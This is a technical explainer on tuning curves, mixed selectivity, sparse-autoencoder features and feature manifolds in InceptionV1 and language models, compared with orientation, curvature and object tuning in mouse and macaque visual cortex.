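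Some neurons in the brain respond to combinations of things, apparently for good reason. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and working memory. They describe single neurons there as tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task, a property called mixed selectivity.

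A simple task shows why mixtures can be useful. An animal sees picture A or B, followed by picture A′ or B′. A later neuron should fire for the matching pairs, A with A′ and B with B′, and stay silent for the other two. Suppose that each neuron feeding into it responds to only one picture, and that it fires when its total input exceeds a threshold t. Then the weights must satisfy

w_A + w_A′ > t and w_B + w_B′ > t

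w_A + w_B′ ≤ t and w_B + w_A′ ≤ t

Adding the inequalities in the top line shows that the sum of all four weights must be greater than 2t, while adding those in the bottom line shows that the same sum must be at most 2t, so no set of weights can satisfy them all. Adding one neuron that distinguishes A′ from B′ only after picture A solves the problem.

A tuning curve for this extra neuron would depend entirely on the context. The neuron would look like a clean detector for one of the second pictures if tested after picture A, but would seem to have no preference if tested after picture B. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cats and to cars separately, whereas this neuron responds to a particular combination, so listing the individual pictures that excite it wouldn't fully describe it.

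Mixed selectivity is well established for neurons far from the eyes, but recent work suggests that describing neurons in the visual cortex also takes more than one stimulus. Karantzas and colleagues recorded from macaque V1 and V4 and found that many neurons fire more in response to one feature and less in response to another. The suppressing feature isn't simply the opposite of the preferred one. In V1, the least effective images could differ from the most effective ones in spatial frequency, phase and texture as well as orientation, so an orientation tuning curve would miss much of the suppression.

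The researchers simulated an idealised simple cell and an idealised complex cell to check whether standard cell types could explain the result. The simple cell's least effective images had its preferred orientation, but with the light and dark stripes shifted. The complex cell's least effective images had nothing in common with one another. The real neurons matched neither simulated cell, because their least effective images resembled one another about as consistently as their most effective images did.

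The pattern doesn't apply to every neuron. Karantzas and colleagues looked for suppressing features only in neurons that responded in a graded way to most images. These were 315 of the 443 V1 neurons and 168 of the 205 V4 neurons whose responses their models predicted well. The researchers separated them from more selective neurons by the skewness (lopsidedness) of their response distributions, with a cut-off of 2. If 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases with exponentially distributed strengths, its activations have a skewness of about 6, so it would count as selective.

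Their evidence also comes largely from the networks they trained to imitate the neurons. They checked the networks' predictions against real responses to 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4, and the predictions correctly identified images that lowered the graded neurons' firing below baseline. They left out nearly half of the V4 neurons because the networks predicted their responses too poorly. Even for the graded V4 neurons, an image's similarity to the most and least effective images explained on average only 23% of the variation in the predicted responses.

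*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study that describes monkey visual neurons in words, accounts for the finding by using both the most and the least activating images, because the most activating images alone would capture "only half of the encoding axis" for neurons of this kind. A rectified unit is different because later layers never receive its negative values. For 3b:379, an overlooked function is most likely to be found in the weak positive responses, which neither the top examples nor the peak of a tuning curve would show.

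## Tuning curves for learned directions instead of single neurons

If a layer spreads its features over combinations of units, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the tuning curve of a single unit may not describe any one feature. Researchers can instead plot tuning curves for the patterns learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small extra network, trained on the activations of one layer, that rewrites them as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set.

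### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of a layer's activations at one image position. The SAE computes an activation f_i for each of its features, then uses those activations to rebuild x:

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

The weights w_i determine when feature i fires. The direction d_i is the pattern of activity across the units that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂, and b and the c_i are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

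‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features and so keeps most of them at zero for any one input. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. The number of features divided by the number of units is the expansion factor. It is usually well above 1, so that the SAE has room for features that share units.

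An orientation tuning curve for a feature plots f_i as the stimulus rotates. If a_j(θ) is the response of unit j to a curve at angle θ, the feature's response to the same curve is

max(0, c_i + Σ_j w_ij · a_j(θ))

A feature's tuning curve is a weighted sum of the units' tuning curves, shifted by a constant and rectified. A single unit's tuning curve is the special case in which only that unit has a non-zero weight.

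### The missing curve detectors

Liv Gorton applied this method to InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. She trained one SAE on each of the first five layers, with an expansion factor of 2 in conv2d0, 4 in the next two layers and 8 in mixed3a and mixed3b. The training data were 5 billion activations from ImageNet pictures, taken from ten positions per picture. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations, so she sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations.

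Mixed3b consists of parallel branches that process patches of different sizes, and the curve detectors are concentrated in the branch with 5 by 5 patches. Gorton trained the mixed3b SAE on that branch alone to save computation. The branch has 96 units, so the SAE had 768 features.

She then repeated the 2020 experiment with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, plotting features next to neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations where none of the ten neurons peaked, filling several gaps in the radial tuning curve.

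Features in other families also looked simpler than the units they came from. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side, and the SAE appeared to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Olah and colleagues hadn't been able to categorise unit 44 of conv2d1, which the SAE split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns.

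A feature with a clean tuning curve, like a neuron with one, may also respond to something the drawings leave out. Gorton partly addressed this problem by looking at photographs from ten evenly spaced intervals of each feature's activation, instead of only the strongest examples.

Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents its results as examples. She felt that they represent a general trend, but she didn't try to defend this systematically. Training on one branch was a larger compromise than she had expected. In an appendix to the later version, she reports SAEs trained on the whole of mixed3b, where many features were spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the restriction probably affected them less than most, but she notes that an SAE trained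 on a single branch will still miss some features.

### Splitting unit 359

The SAE decomposed unit 359 of mixed3b, a double curve detector, mainly into three features. Two were single curve detectors, one for each of the unit's orientations, and the third was another double curve detector.

Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a failure of the SAE. She trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties and found the corresponding features in each. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and the two single features' maximum activations rose.

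A small example shows why the penalty could have this effect. Suppose a curve at one orientation activates unit 359 with strength 3 and a second unit with strength 4, while a curve at the other orientation activates unit 359 with strength 3 and a third unit with strength 4. An SAE could reconstruct both perfectly with one feature per orientation, and the penalty for each curve would be 5λ, since a vector with components 3 and 4 has length 5. It could reconstruct them equally well with a double feature for unit 359 and separate features for the other two units, but the penalty for each curve would then be 3λ + 4λ = 7λ. The larger λ is, the more this difference favours the single-curve features.

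The penalty would split the double feature in this way whether or not the network's later layers use unit 359 as a single feature, so the split cannot show how those layers use it. It does show that other units in the branch respond differently to the two kinds of curve, because otherwise the SAE could not have separated them. This is consistent with unit 359 having two functions that the rest of the layer keeps separate.

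### Were the gaps real?

The gaps may have been an artefact of looking at single neurons. In that case, mixed3b has curve detectors for orientations all the way round the circle, but some are spread over several neurons. Alternatively, the layer may respond to a continuous range of orientations, which an SAE divides into as many pieces as its size and sparsity penalty allow. Some of those pieces would inevitably fall in the gaps.

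The new tuning curves can't decide between the two, because a direction that peaks in a gap is easy to construct. Take the invented family of ten curve units from earlier, spaced 36 degrees apart, and remove the unit at 0 degrees. Then define a feature from the four nearest units that remain:

f = max(0, a₃₆ + a₋₃₆ − 2a₇₂ − 2a₋₇₂)

| Orientation of the curve | Units at ±36°, added | Units at ±72°, added | Feature |
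|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| 18° | 1.01 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| 30° | 1.07 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 36° | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 54° | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The feature's tuning curve has a single peak at 0 degrees and a half-width of 30 degrees, slightly narrower than the units' 34. No unit in this invented layer was specialised for curves at 0 degrees; overlapping tuning curves are enough to produce such a direction. In the real layer, a direction can also draw on the double curve detectors, which respond in the gaps.

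Gorton's features came from training without any information about orientation, instead of being constructed this way, which is better evidence that the directions are useful for describing the layer. But they are useful under either reading, because a single feature that points at the pattern for a missing orientation incurs a smaller penalty than two neighbouring features that add up to it.

A gap may also mean that the layer represents an orientation more weakly, which the new plots can't show. In the invented layer, a curve at 0 degrees produces an activation vector of length 0.66, compared with 1.20 for a curve at 180 degrees. The layer still represents the missing orientation, but about half as strongly. Gorton's plots give activations in standard deviations, which would make a weak feature look much like a strong one.

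### Curves as a closed loop

The second reading suggests treating a layer's activations together, as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. As a drawn curve rotates through 360 degrees, the point traces a loop. A tuning curve is the response along one direction at each point on this loop. Each of the ten curve detectors is a direction along one axis, and each SAE feature is another direction. A gap is a stretch of the loop that doesn't come close to any axis.

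Researchers call a structure of this kind a feature manifold. A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. Chris Olah, in an essay in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), describes a feature manifold as an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Each point on the loop defines a ray from the origin, and points farther out along that ray represent a stronger curve at the same orientation. No ray is more fundamental than the others, so the loop doesn't contain a definite number of curve detectors.

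A slight rotation changes a picture's pixels only slightly, so any layer's activations will trace a closed loop as the picture turns, even if the layer doesn't detect curves. Finding a loop is therefore not very informative by itself. Olah's test is whether the representation is continuous in a meaningful way. For the days of the week, if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday in the model's activations, that favours a continuous structure over seven separate features. The curve family meets this standard fairly well, since activation passes gradually from one detector to the next as a photograph turns.

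The loop can bend through more than two dimensions. For the complete invented family, the best-fitting plane accounts for only 64% of the variation around the loop, while four dimensions account for 91% and six for 98%. Narrower tuning curves make the loop bend through more dimensions.

Two neurons could represent an angle by its sine and cosine, so it isn't obvious why a network would use about ten. Olah and Joshua Batson raised this question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) and studied it in a toy network trained on points around a circle. They varied how finely the network had to distinguish positions and saw what they described as "emergent discretization", in which separate units come to represent a continuous range. If this also happens in InceptionV1, the ten neurons reflect something the network does rather than ten arbitrary views of the loop. Olah and Batson called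 the results extremely preliminary and warned that one of the patterns might be a failure of training.

### How many pieces an SAE makes

The sparsity penalty gives an SAE a reason to cut a loop finely. Suppose the loop is a flat circle of radius 1 and the SAE has N evenly spaced features of length 1, separated by an angle Δ. If it reconstructs every point exactly from the two nearest features, the average penalty around the circle is

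λ · tan(Δ/2) / (Δ/2), with Δ in radians

| Features | Spacing | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273λ |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055λ |
| 10 | 36° | 1.034λ |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006λ |

The penalty can never fall below λ, so each further cut helps less than the one before.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from such a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divided it into progressively smaller arcs, one per feature, so the number of pieces depended on the size of the SAE. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. The researchers worry that an SAE that keeps subdividing a few common loops could have fewer features left for rare ones. In one of their simulations, 100 million SAE features covered only 3 million features of the data.

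The result changed when the points also varied in their distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2. Adding features then stopped helping the SAEs at about two per dimension, apparently one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case and probably the strongest argument against the idea that SAEs would keep dividing the points among ever more features.

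The encoder probably explains the difference. Each feature has one fixed threshold, so the arc it fires on widens as the input gets stronger. A feature that fires within 26 degrees of its direction at a distance of 1 fires within 63 degrees at a distance of 2 and never fires at a distance of 0.5. Narrow arcs that work at one strength therefore don't work at others. Curves in photographs vary widely in strength, so mixed3b should resemble this second case. But the toy shapes were circles and spheres, and Michaud and colleagues say they don't know how a loop that bends through many extra dimensions would behave.

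Michaud and colleagues also looked at mixed3b itself, using an SAE with an expansion factor of 16 and 7,680 features. A meaningful fraction of the features pointed in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour, as expected if many of them shared a loop. This would also happen if the SAE had learned some features twice, which this kind of penalty does little to prevent. The researchers don't determine which explanation is right. Counting the distinct curve features in SAEs of several sizes would be a more direct test, but Gorton's curve plots come from a single expansion factor.

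In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. They found ten features that track how many characters the current line already has. One fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation along it. A reconstruction from the ten features follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

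Gurnee and colleagues report that these features recur in learned sets of different sizes, though some split further by line width. They conclude that the features divide the curve canonically. This is the best evidence against the view that the size of the set alone determines the number of pieces, but it comes from character counts, which have two ends and features that get wider as the count grows. Orientations form a loop on which each is much like the next, so there may be less to determine where the boundaries between features lie.

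### Studying the loop as a whole

Other results make single features look less canonical. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features fires for every point and serves as a set of coordinates. In shattering, each feature fires for its own small region. In dilution, which lies between the two, many partly redundant features fire for overlapping regions. On artificial data with known shapes, shattering occurred when the SAE could use too few features at once, and dilution when it could use too many.

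In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE all showed dilution. Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves for features that respond to years. Some features encoded the decade, while others fired for years with the same last digit. The curve of a last-digit feature has many equal peaks and makes sense only alongside the curves of the other features. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same research, gives the example of temperature, with one feature that fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Each feature's label is accurate for its part of the range but doesn't show that the two features belong to one scale.

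The paper also offers an explanation for why separate SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features. If there are many equally good ways to tile a manifold, each training run may find a different one. If this applies to mixed3b, a second SAE could have curve features with other preferred orientations and describe the layer just as well. The exact angles in Gorton's radial plot would then be partly accidental, but the coverage of the gaps would not.

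Group crosscoders, which Gorton used to recover families of features automatically, come closer to representing the loop as one object. An ordinary SAE feature has one direction, whereas a group crosscoder feature has 32, one for each rotated or mirrored version of the image. For a curve feature, the 16 directions for rotations are points on the loop, 22.5 degrees apart. Each feature's definition therefore includes the tuning of the whole family.

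The method can't show that the loop is continuous, because Gorton chose the 16 steps in advance and the crosscoder has no information about the angles in between. It also needs a transformation that someone can apply to the image, and no simple operation turns one breed of dog into another. Gorton mentions evidence that curve features form a manifold, but cites only a social media post for it.

Fel and colleagues use a more general method for vision models, which needs no list of transformations. Their block-sparse featurizers learn small groups of directions and switch each group on or off as a unit. These groups describe a model's activations more compactly than single directions do when the size of the description itself is counted. The concepts they recover typically have two to four dimensions. For a curve family, for example, the choice of group would indicate that a curve is present,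 and the position within the group would give its orientation.

Evidence from the later layers of InceptionV1 is thinner. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layers mixed4a to mixed4e, keeping only the 32 strongest features for each input. In two-dimensional UMAP maps of the mixed4b and mixed4c features, the animal features formed a ring around the others. UMAP tries to keep similar items close together but can distort larger shapes, so the features may not form a ring in the layer itself. Bozoukov didn't test whether moving around the ring corresponds to a gradual change, such as in the direction an animal faces.

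Moving the activations along a loop and measuring how the output changes would give stronger evidence than any map. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular features in language models by grouping similar SAE directions. When they moved a model's activations around one of these circles during a modular addition task, its answers changed predictably. Gorton's work on curve features doesn't include an equivalent experiment, which would mean shifting the activations of mixed3b to an orientation in a gap and checking whether later units respond as if the curve had turned.

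## How closely network units resemble cortical neurons

Curve detectors and V1 cells both have bell-shaped orientation tuning curves, but that alone doesn't make them much alike, because almost any detector that responds most to one angle and less as the stimulus rotates away from it will produce such a curve. A closer comparison has to include properties the curve doesn't show, such as whether the response depends on which side of an edge is darker, or whether the tuning width changes with contrast.

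The resemblance also depends on the animal. Hubel and Wiesel studied cats and monkeys, but many recent comparisons use mice. A Gabor filter, with parallel stripes at a single orientation, describes many V1 cells in primates reasonably well but works less well for mice. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, used small patches of drifting stripes and found that orientation tuning can vary from one part of a mouse neuron's receptive field to another. Ayzenshtat, Jackson and Yuste (2016), in *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex*, found that a neuron's selectivity also depends on the width of the stripes. Pattadkal, Mato and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex*, found evidence that the preferred orientation shifts with stripe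 width, whereas that of an ordinary Gabor filter would stay the same.

The first layer of InceptionV1 has Gabor filters, though rather messy ones, which make it closer to the textbook account of primate V1 than to mouse V1.

### Ignoring which side is dark

The edge units of conv2d1, also called complex Gabor units, are the clearest parallel to V1 complex cells. They can respond to an edge regardless of which side is darker because the Gabor filters they add up almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other.

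Let φ be the offset between the stripes in an image and the stripes in a filter, measured so that 360 degrees is one full cycle of light and dark. Ignoring a constant factor, the filter's pre-activation at its preferred orientation is cos φ, so its activation is max(0, cos φ). Swapping light and dark adds 180 degrees to φ, which reduces the activation of a responding filter to zero. The filter with the opposite weights computes max(0, −cos φ), and the sum of the two activations is |cos φ|, which stays the same after the swap.

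The response still falls to zero at a phase φ of 90 degrees, where the stripes straddle both filters equally. A unit can respond at this phase too if it adds a second pair of filters, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, which contributes |sin φ|.

| Offset φ | One filter | One opposite pair | Two pairs, a quarter cycle apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
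| 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 135° | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard model of a complex cell, the energy model, squares the filters' outputs before adding them. Since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, its response doesn't depend on the offset. The idealised unit in the table only rectifies its inputs, so its response varies by 41% with the offset. The real units are less regular than this, and the Circuits researchers describe them as only relatively invariant to an edge's exact position.

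Anyone can confirm this arrangement in InceptionV1 by reading the weights, whereas Hubel and Wiesel could only infer it in the cortex. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence from a mouse whose neurons other researchers had recorded and then reconstructed with an electron microscope. To measure a neuron's invariance, Ding, Tran and colleagues used a model of the neuron to generate twenty images that were as different as possible but should each produce at least 85% of its strongest response. A neuron is more invariant if its images differ more. They scaled their diversity index so that an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1.

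Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron scored on average 0.16 higher for invariance than the sending one. For pairs of neurons that ran close together without connecting, the difference was 0.14. This is consistent with the idea that neurons build invariance by combining less invariant inputs, but the effect is small and the pairs include only 19 sending neurons. Most mouse neurons lay somewhere between the two ideals, and only a small subset resembled complex cells. The edge units of conv2d0 and conv2d1 therefore match the textbook cell types better than they match a typical mouse neuron.

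### Contrast and tuning width

Lowering the contrast of a striped pattern usually weakens a V1 neuron's response but leaves its tuning width roughly the same. Physiologists call this contrast-invariant tuning. *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits* models firing rate as a contrast factor multiplied by an orientation factor, so lower contrast scales the whole tuning curve down without changing its shape.

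A unit with a rectifier needn't keep the same tuning width when contrast changes. In the earlier example, the curve detector's pre-activation follows the cosine of the angle, minus a constant, and crosses zero at 45 degrees. Lower contrast shrinks the cosine but not the constant, so the unit responds to a narrower range of angles.

| Contrast | Peak response, relative to full contrast | Half-width |
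|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 31° |
| 90% | 0.66 | 27° |
| 80% | 0.32 | 20° |
| 70% | 0.00 | none |

Cortical neurons have firing thresholds too, so they ought to face the same problem. One explanation for why they largely avoid it is that their inputs fluctuate at random. A weak stimulus then crosses the threshold on some trials and not on others, and the average over many trials rises smoothly instead of starting abruptly. If the average response is close to a power of the input, it can be written as

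(c · g(θ))^p = c^p · g(θ)^p

where c is the contrast and g(θ) is the input at angle θ. Contrast then changes only the height of the curve. InceptionV1 has no random fluctuations and can't use this mechanism. Another explanation is normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring neurons divides each neuron's response. InceptionV1 does include normalisation steps in its early layers, so its later units may be less sensitive to contrast than the table suggests.

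Few studies have measured whether the tuning width of network units changes with contrast. In their study of models of mouse V1, Lima and colleagues tested units at eight contrasts, but only at each unit's preferred orientation and stripe width, and they measured orientation tuning only at full contrast. Their data therefore show how the peak grows with contrast, but not whether the width changes. For the curve detectors in InceptionV1, it would be easy to redraw the synthetic curves at several contrasts and compare the half-widths.

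### Noise

Neurons respond variably and network units do not, which limits how far one can transfer claims about information from one to the other. For a neuron whose noise has a normal distribution with variance σ² at every angle, the Fisher information about the angle is

I(θ) = T′(θ)² / σ²

where T′ is the slope of the tuning curve. If σ is zero, the formula gives infinite information wherever the curve isn't flat. Taken literally, a network unit could distinguish any two nearby angles on the slope of its curve, down to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

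For a given tuning curve, the kind of noise also determines the angle at which a neuron is most informative. For the invented unit with the response exp(4(cos θ − 1)), that angle is 28 degrees from the peak if the noise is constant, because the slope is steepest there. If the noise variance σ² instead equals the average response T(θ), as it roughly does for many cortical neurons, the angle is 39 degrees from the peak.

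Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning curves, neuronal variability, and sensory coding*, found that which stimuli a neuron encodes best also depends on how much its responses vary. When they vary little, the neuron best encodes stimuli on the slopes of its tuning curve. As variability increases, the best-encoded stimulus can move to the peak. Someone who says a network unit "encodes" its preferred orientation is therefore applying a claim that, for neurons, depends on this variability.

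The closest thing to noise in a network is variation in everything other than the angle. The wisps, or fine streaks, in the heatmaps for curve detectors show that a unit's activation is an imprecise guide to the angle, even though nothing in the network is random. Later layers could in principle learn to correct for these deviations because the same image always produces the same deviation, unlike a neuron's random fluctuations, which differ each time.

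Noise in neurons' responses also complicates any score for how well a network predicts them. *A Rotation-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Network Model of Primary Visual Cortex* (Ecker, Sinz and colleagues, 2018) compared its model's predictions with each neuron's average response over 20 presentations and found an average correlation of 0.47. Even a perfect model would score below 1 on this test, because an average of 20 responses still contains some noise. Ding and colleagues report a median of 0.71 after correcting for noise, and that correction alone means the two scores can't be fairly compared directly.

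### Curvature

Olah and colleagues noted in *Zoom In* that neuroscientists already believed brains contain curve detectors. According to Ecker and colleagues, the imaging study *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* (Tang and colleagues, 2018) found that about half of V1 neurons were selective for complex patterns such as curvature, corners and junctions, not just oriented lines. The best-known work on curvature, though, concerns V4, a later visual area.

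Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape representation in area V4*, showed macaques several hundred simple shapes whose outlines combined convex and concave parts. Many V4 neurons responded to a particular curvature at a particular place on the outline, for example a sharp point at the upper right, across shapes that differed elsewhere. One can describe such a neuron with a pair of bell curves:

r = k · max over the outline of exp(−(κ − κ₀)² / 2σ_κ²) · exp(−(α − α₀)² / 2σ_α²)

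At each point on the outline, κ is the curvature and α is the angular position, the direction of that point from the shape's centre. The neuron responds most strongly to curvature κ₀ at angular position α₀, and the point that best matches these values determines its response.

Angular position differs slightly from the orientation of a curve. The left side of a disc and a notch cut into the right side of a disc both contain an arc shaped like "(". The arc is convex on the disc's left side and concave in the notch, so a V4 neuron tuned to one should respond weakly to the other. A curve detector in mixed3b responds to the arc largely regardless of colour and fill, so it would probably respond to both. Curve detectors resemble V4 neurons in being tuned to curvature and direction, but there is less reason to think that their responses depend on which side of the curve belongs to the object.

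Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, ran the V4 experiment on AlexNet with the same kind of shapes. They found many units whose selectivity for boundary curvature approached that of exemplary V4 neurons, and that stayed selective when the shape moved. For some of these units, particularly in the middle layers, the photographs that activated them most also seemed to fit a preference for object boundaries.

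The results from photographs are an important check on those from simple shapes. Together, the two sets of results make it plausible that training on photographs produces V4-like tuning. They don't establish that InceptionV1's ten curve detectors have this tuning, because those detectors belong to a different network and Cammarata and colleagues tested them with separate curves instead of whole outlines.

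### Objects that rotate

The resemblance is weaker in later layers. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, compared the last three layers of AlexNet and of VGG-16, a deeper classifier, with published recordings from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late visual area that helps primates recognise objects. IT neurons tend to have a roughly Gaussian tuning curve with one peak as an object rotates, though a minority respond to two views about 180 degrees apart and a very few respond to every view.

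Tripp rotated three computer models about a vertical axis: an object made of bent wire, a scooter and a human head. For the wire object and the scooter, the network units' tuning curves typically had several peaks. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because scooters are an ImageNet category, although the wire object was unlike anything in the training photographs. For the wire object, units in the third-last layer of AlexNet came closest to IT. Their peaks were fairly narrow, but they had two instead of one, perhaps because the training photographs included mirror-image copies.

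Unit responses to the head matched those of cortical neurons more closely. Some units preferred the front view and others responded similarly to the left and right profiles, as do cells in face-selective parts of IT. Tripp also rotated pictures of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana in the image plane, and the tuning curves of most units in the second-last layer of AlexNet again had several peaks.

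The plots show example curves from the first ten sufficiently active units in each case, so they don't establish what proportion of units have several peaks. Tripp smoothed the curves by averaging neighbouring points, which tends to merge peaks and is unlikely to have created them. Both networks are old, and later ones may differ.

The extra peaks distinguish the units from the IT neurons, but a unit can have them without having unrelated functions, as the detector for the tops of cups and pans does.

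Other properties in the same study matched better. The range of sizes over which a unit responded at more than half its peak was distributed similarly in the network and in IT. It most often spanned a factor of about 2 in the network and nearly 3 in IT. But one well-known IT neuron preferred the same size for every shape, and few network units did.

Tripp also compared how selective the responses were across about 800 pictures. In IT, the responses of the population to one picture were more unequal than the responses of one neuron to all the pictures. The opposite was true in the networks, partly because some units fired very rarely.

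Very strong responses are rare in V1 too. Ding and colleagues used their models to screen 41 million patches of photographs, and the models predicted that only 0.006% would drive a neuron to 85% of its response to the best synthetic image. For the curve detector 3b:379, the exponential distribution implies that about 0.001% of responses are at least 85% as strong as those to the best drawn curve. The reference images differ too much for a precise comparison, but in both cases an experimenter who relies on ordinary photographs will seldom see the strongest responses.

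### Families of features in mouse V1

Ecker and colleagues tested whether cortical neurons, like the units in a family, share features that differ only in orientation. They recorded 6,005 neurons from one mouse while it viewed 5,500 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, then trained a network to predict the responses. Each filter in the network had eight copies, rotated in 45-degree steps. The final layer had only 16 features, each at all eight orientations. The model predicted each neuron's response from a weighted combination of these features at the neuron's position in the image.

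The network with rotated copies of its features reached a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.39 to 0.42 for ordinary convolutional networks. The features also worked for neurons that the researchers had left out when training them, with a correlation of 0.46. Most neurons needed only one to four features, and for 63% of them a single feature accounted for more than half of the total squared weight. These results suggest that treating mouse neurons as rotated versions of shared features is useful, though the designers built the rotation into the model rather than discovering it there.

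The researchers generated images that should excite representative neurons as much as possible, as in feature visualization, to see what the features were. Neurons with the same main feature preferred similar patterns at different orientations. Four of the 16 groups preferred typical Gabor patterns. At least six preferred a central spot with a surround, often lopsided and shaped like a crescent.

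An experimenter could still have drawn orientation tuning curves for many of these neurons by showing them only stripes, because a crescent-shaped surround makes a neuron's response depend on angle, but the curves wouldn't have revealed the crescents. Ecker and colleagues warn against concluding that V1 has exactly 16 types of neuron. The preferred images came from the model and weren't then tested in the mouse.

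### Models that predict neurons equally well

Researchers call a network of this kind a digital twin because they can run experiments on it that would take too long on the animal. Lima and colleagues examined whether twins that predict neurons about equally well also have similar units. They trained each of eight image-processing architectures three times on the same recordings from three freely running mice. They treated each of the 108 outputs of the image-processing part as a unit and tested it with stripes at 16 orientations, 16 offsets and 8 widths.

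They measured orientation selectivity as 1 minus the circular variance, after subtracting each unit's lowest response. It averaged about 0.30 across most of the models, which they regard as broadly compatible with values from mouse V1. The distributions differed between architectures, so training on the same neurons didn't produce the same tuning.

The subtraction was necessary because the units can have negative values, but it can make weak tuning look substantial. A response of 10 + 0.1 cos 2θ barely changes with orientation, but it scores 0.5 with the subtraction and 0.005 without it. Lima and colleagues excluded only units whose responses varied by less than a millionth, whereas Ringach and colleagues required a clear response before including a macaque neuron.

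They also averaged over stripe widths before calculating selectivity, which can lower the score. If a unit scores 0.5 at each of two widths but its preferred orientations differ by 40 degrees, the average of the two equally strong curves scores only 0.38. The preferred orientation of mouse neurons seems to shift with stripe width, so a model that copied the neurons faithfully could look less selective than it is.

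Two models predicted recorded activity about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but differed in how well their units together distinguished orientations. Lima and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's outputs to sort stripes into eight orientations. The classifier was 78% accurate with one model and 61% with the other, compared with 12.5% by chance. Across all the models, this accuracy was only weakly related to the selectivity of single units (r = 0.31), which is reasonable if many units encode orientation together.

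These models learned directly from neurons, so even a close match would be little evidence of whether image classifiers develop brain-like units on their own. How well a classifier matches neurons can also depend on its training images. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur in convolutional neural networks*, suspected that classifiers trained only on sharp photographs rely too heavily on fine detail. They found that networks trained on both clear and blurry images better predicted neural responses to objects. A mismatch between a unit and a neuron may therefore reflect the training images as much as the network's design.

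### A prediction in the other direction

Olah and colleagues hoped that networks could also reveal features that biologists had not yet found. Some neuroscientists they had spoken to suggested that one candidate was high-low frequency detectors, which respond to boundaries between fine and coarse patterns. Olah and colleagues wrote that a successful prediction would be "extremely strong evidence" that networks and brains learn similar features.

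*Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, a 2023 preprint by Ding, Tran and colleagues, described neurons whose receptive fields have two parts. The 2026 paper gives the full account. The researchers recorded mouse neurons one day, trained models of them overnight and showed the mice the resulting synthetic images the next day. For many neurons, the twenty varied images showed that one part of the receptive field responded to almost any piece of a preferred texture, while the other required a particular fixed pattern.

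The live recordings support this division. The varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the single best image, somewhat below the 85% that the models predicted. Images that combined a fixed part with a random piece of texture were 86% as effective as the varied images, but this fell to 31% when texture filled the whole receptive field. A model with a different architecture produced similar images, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one model.

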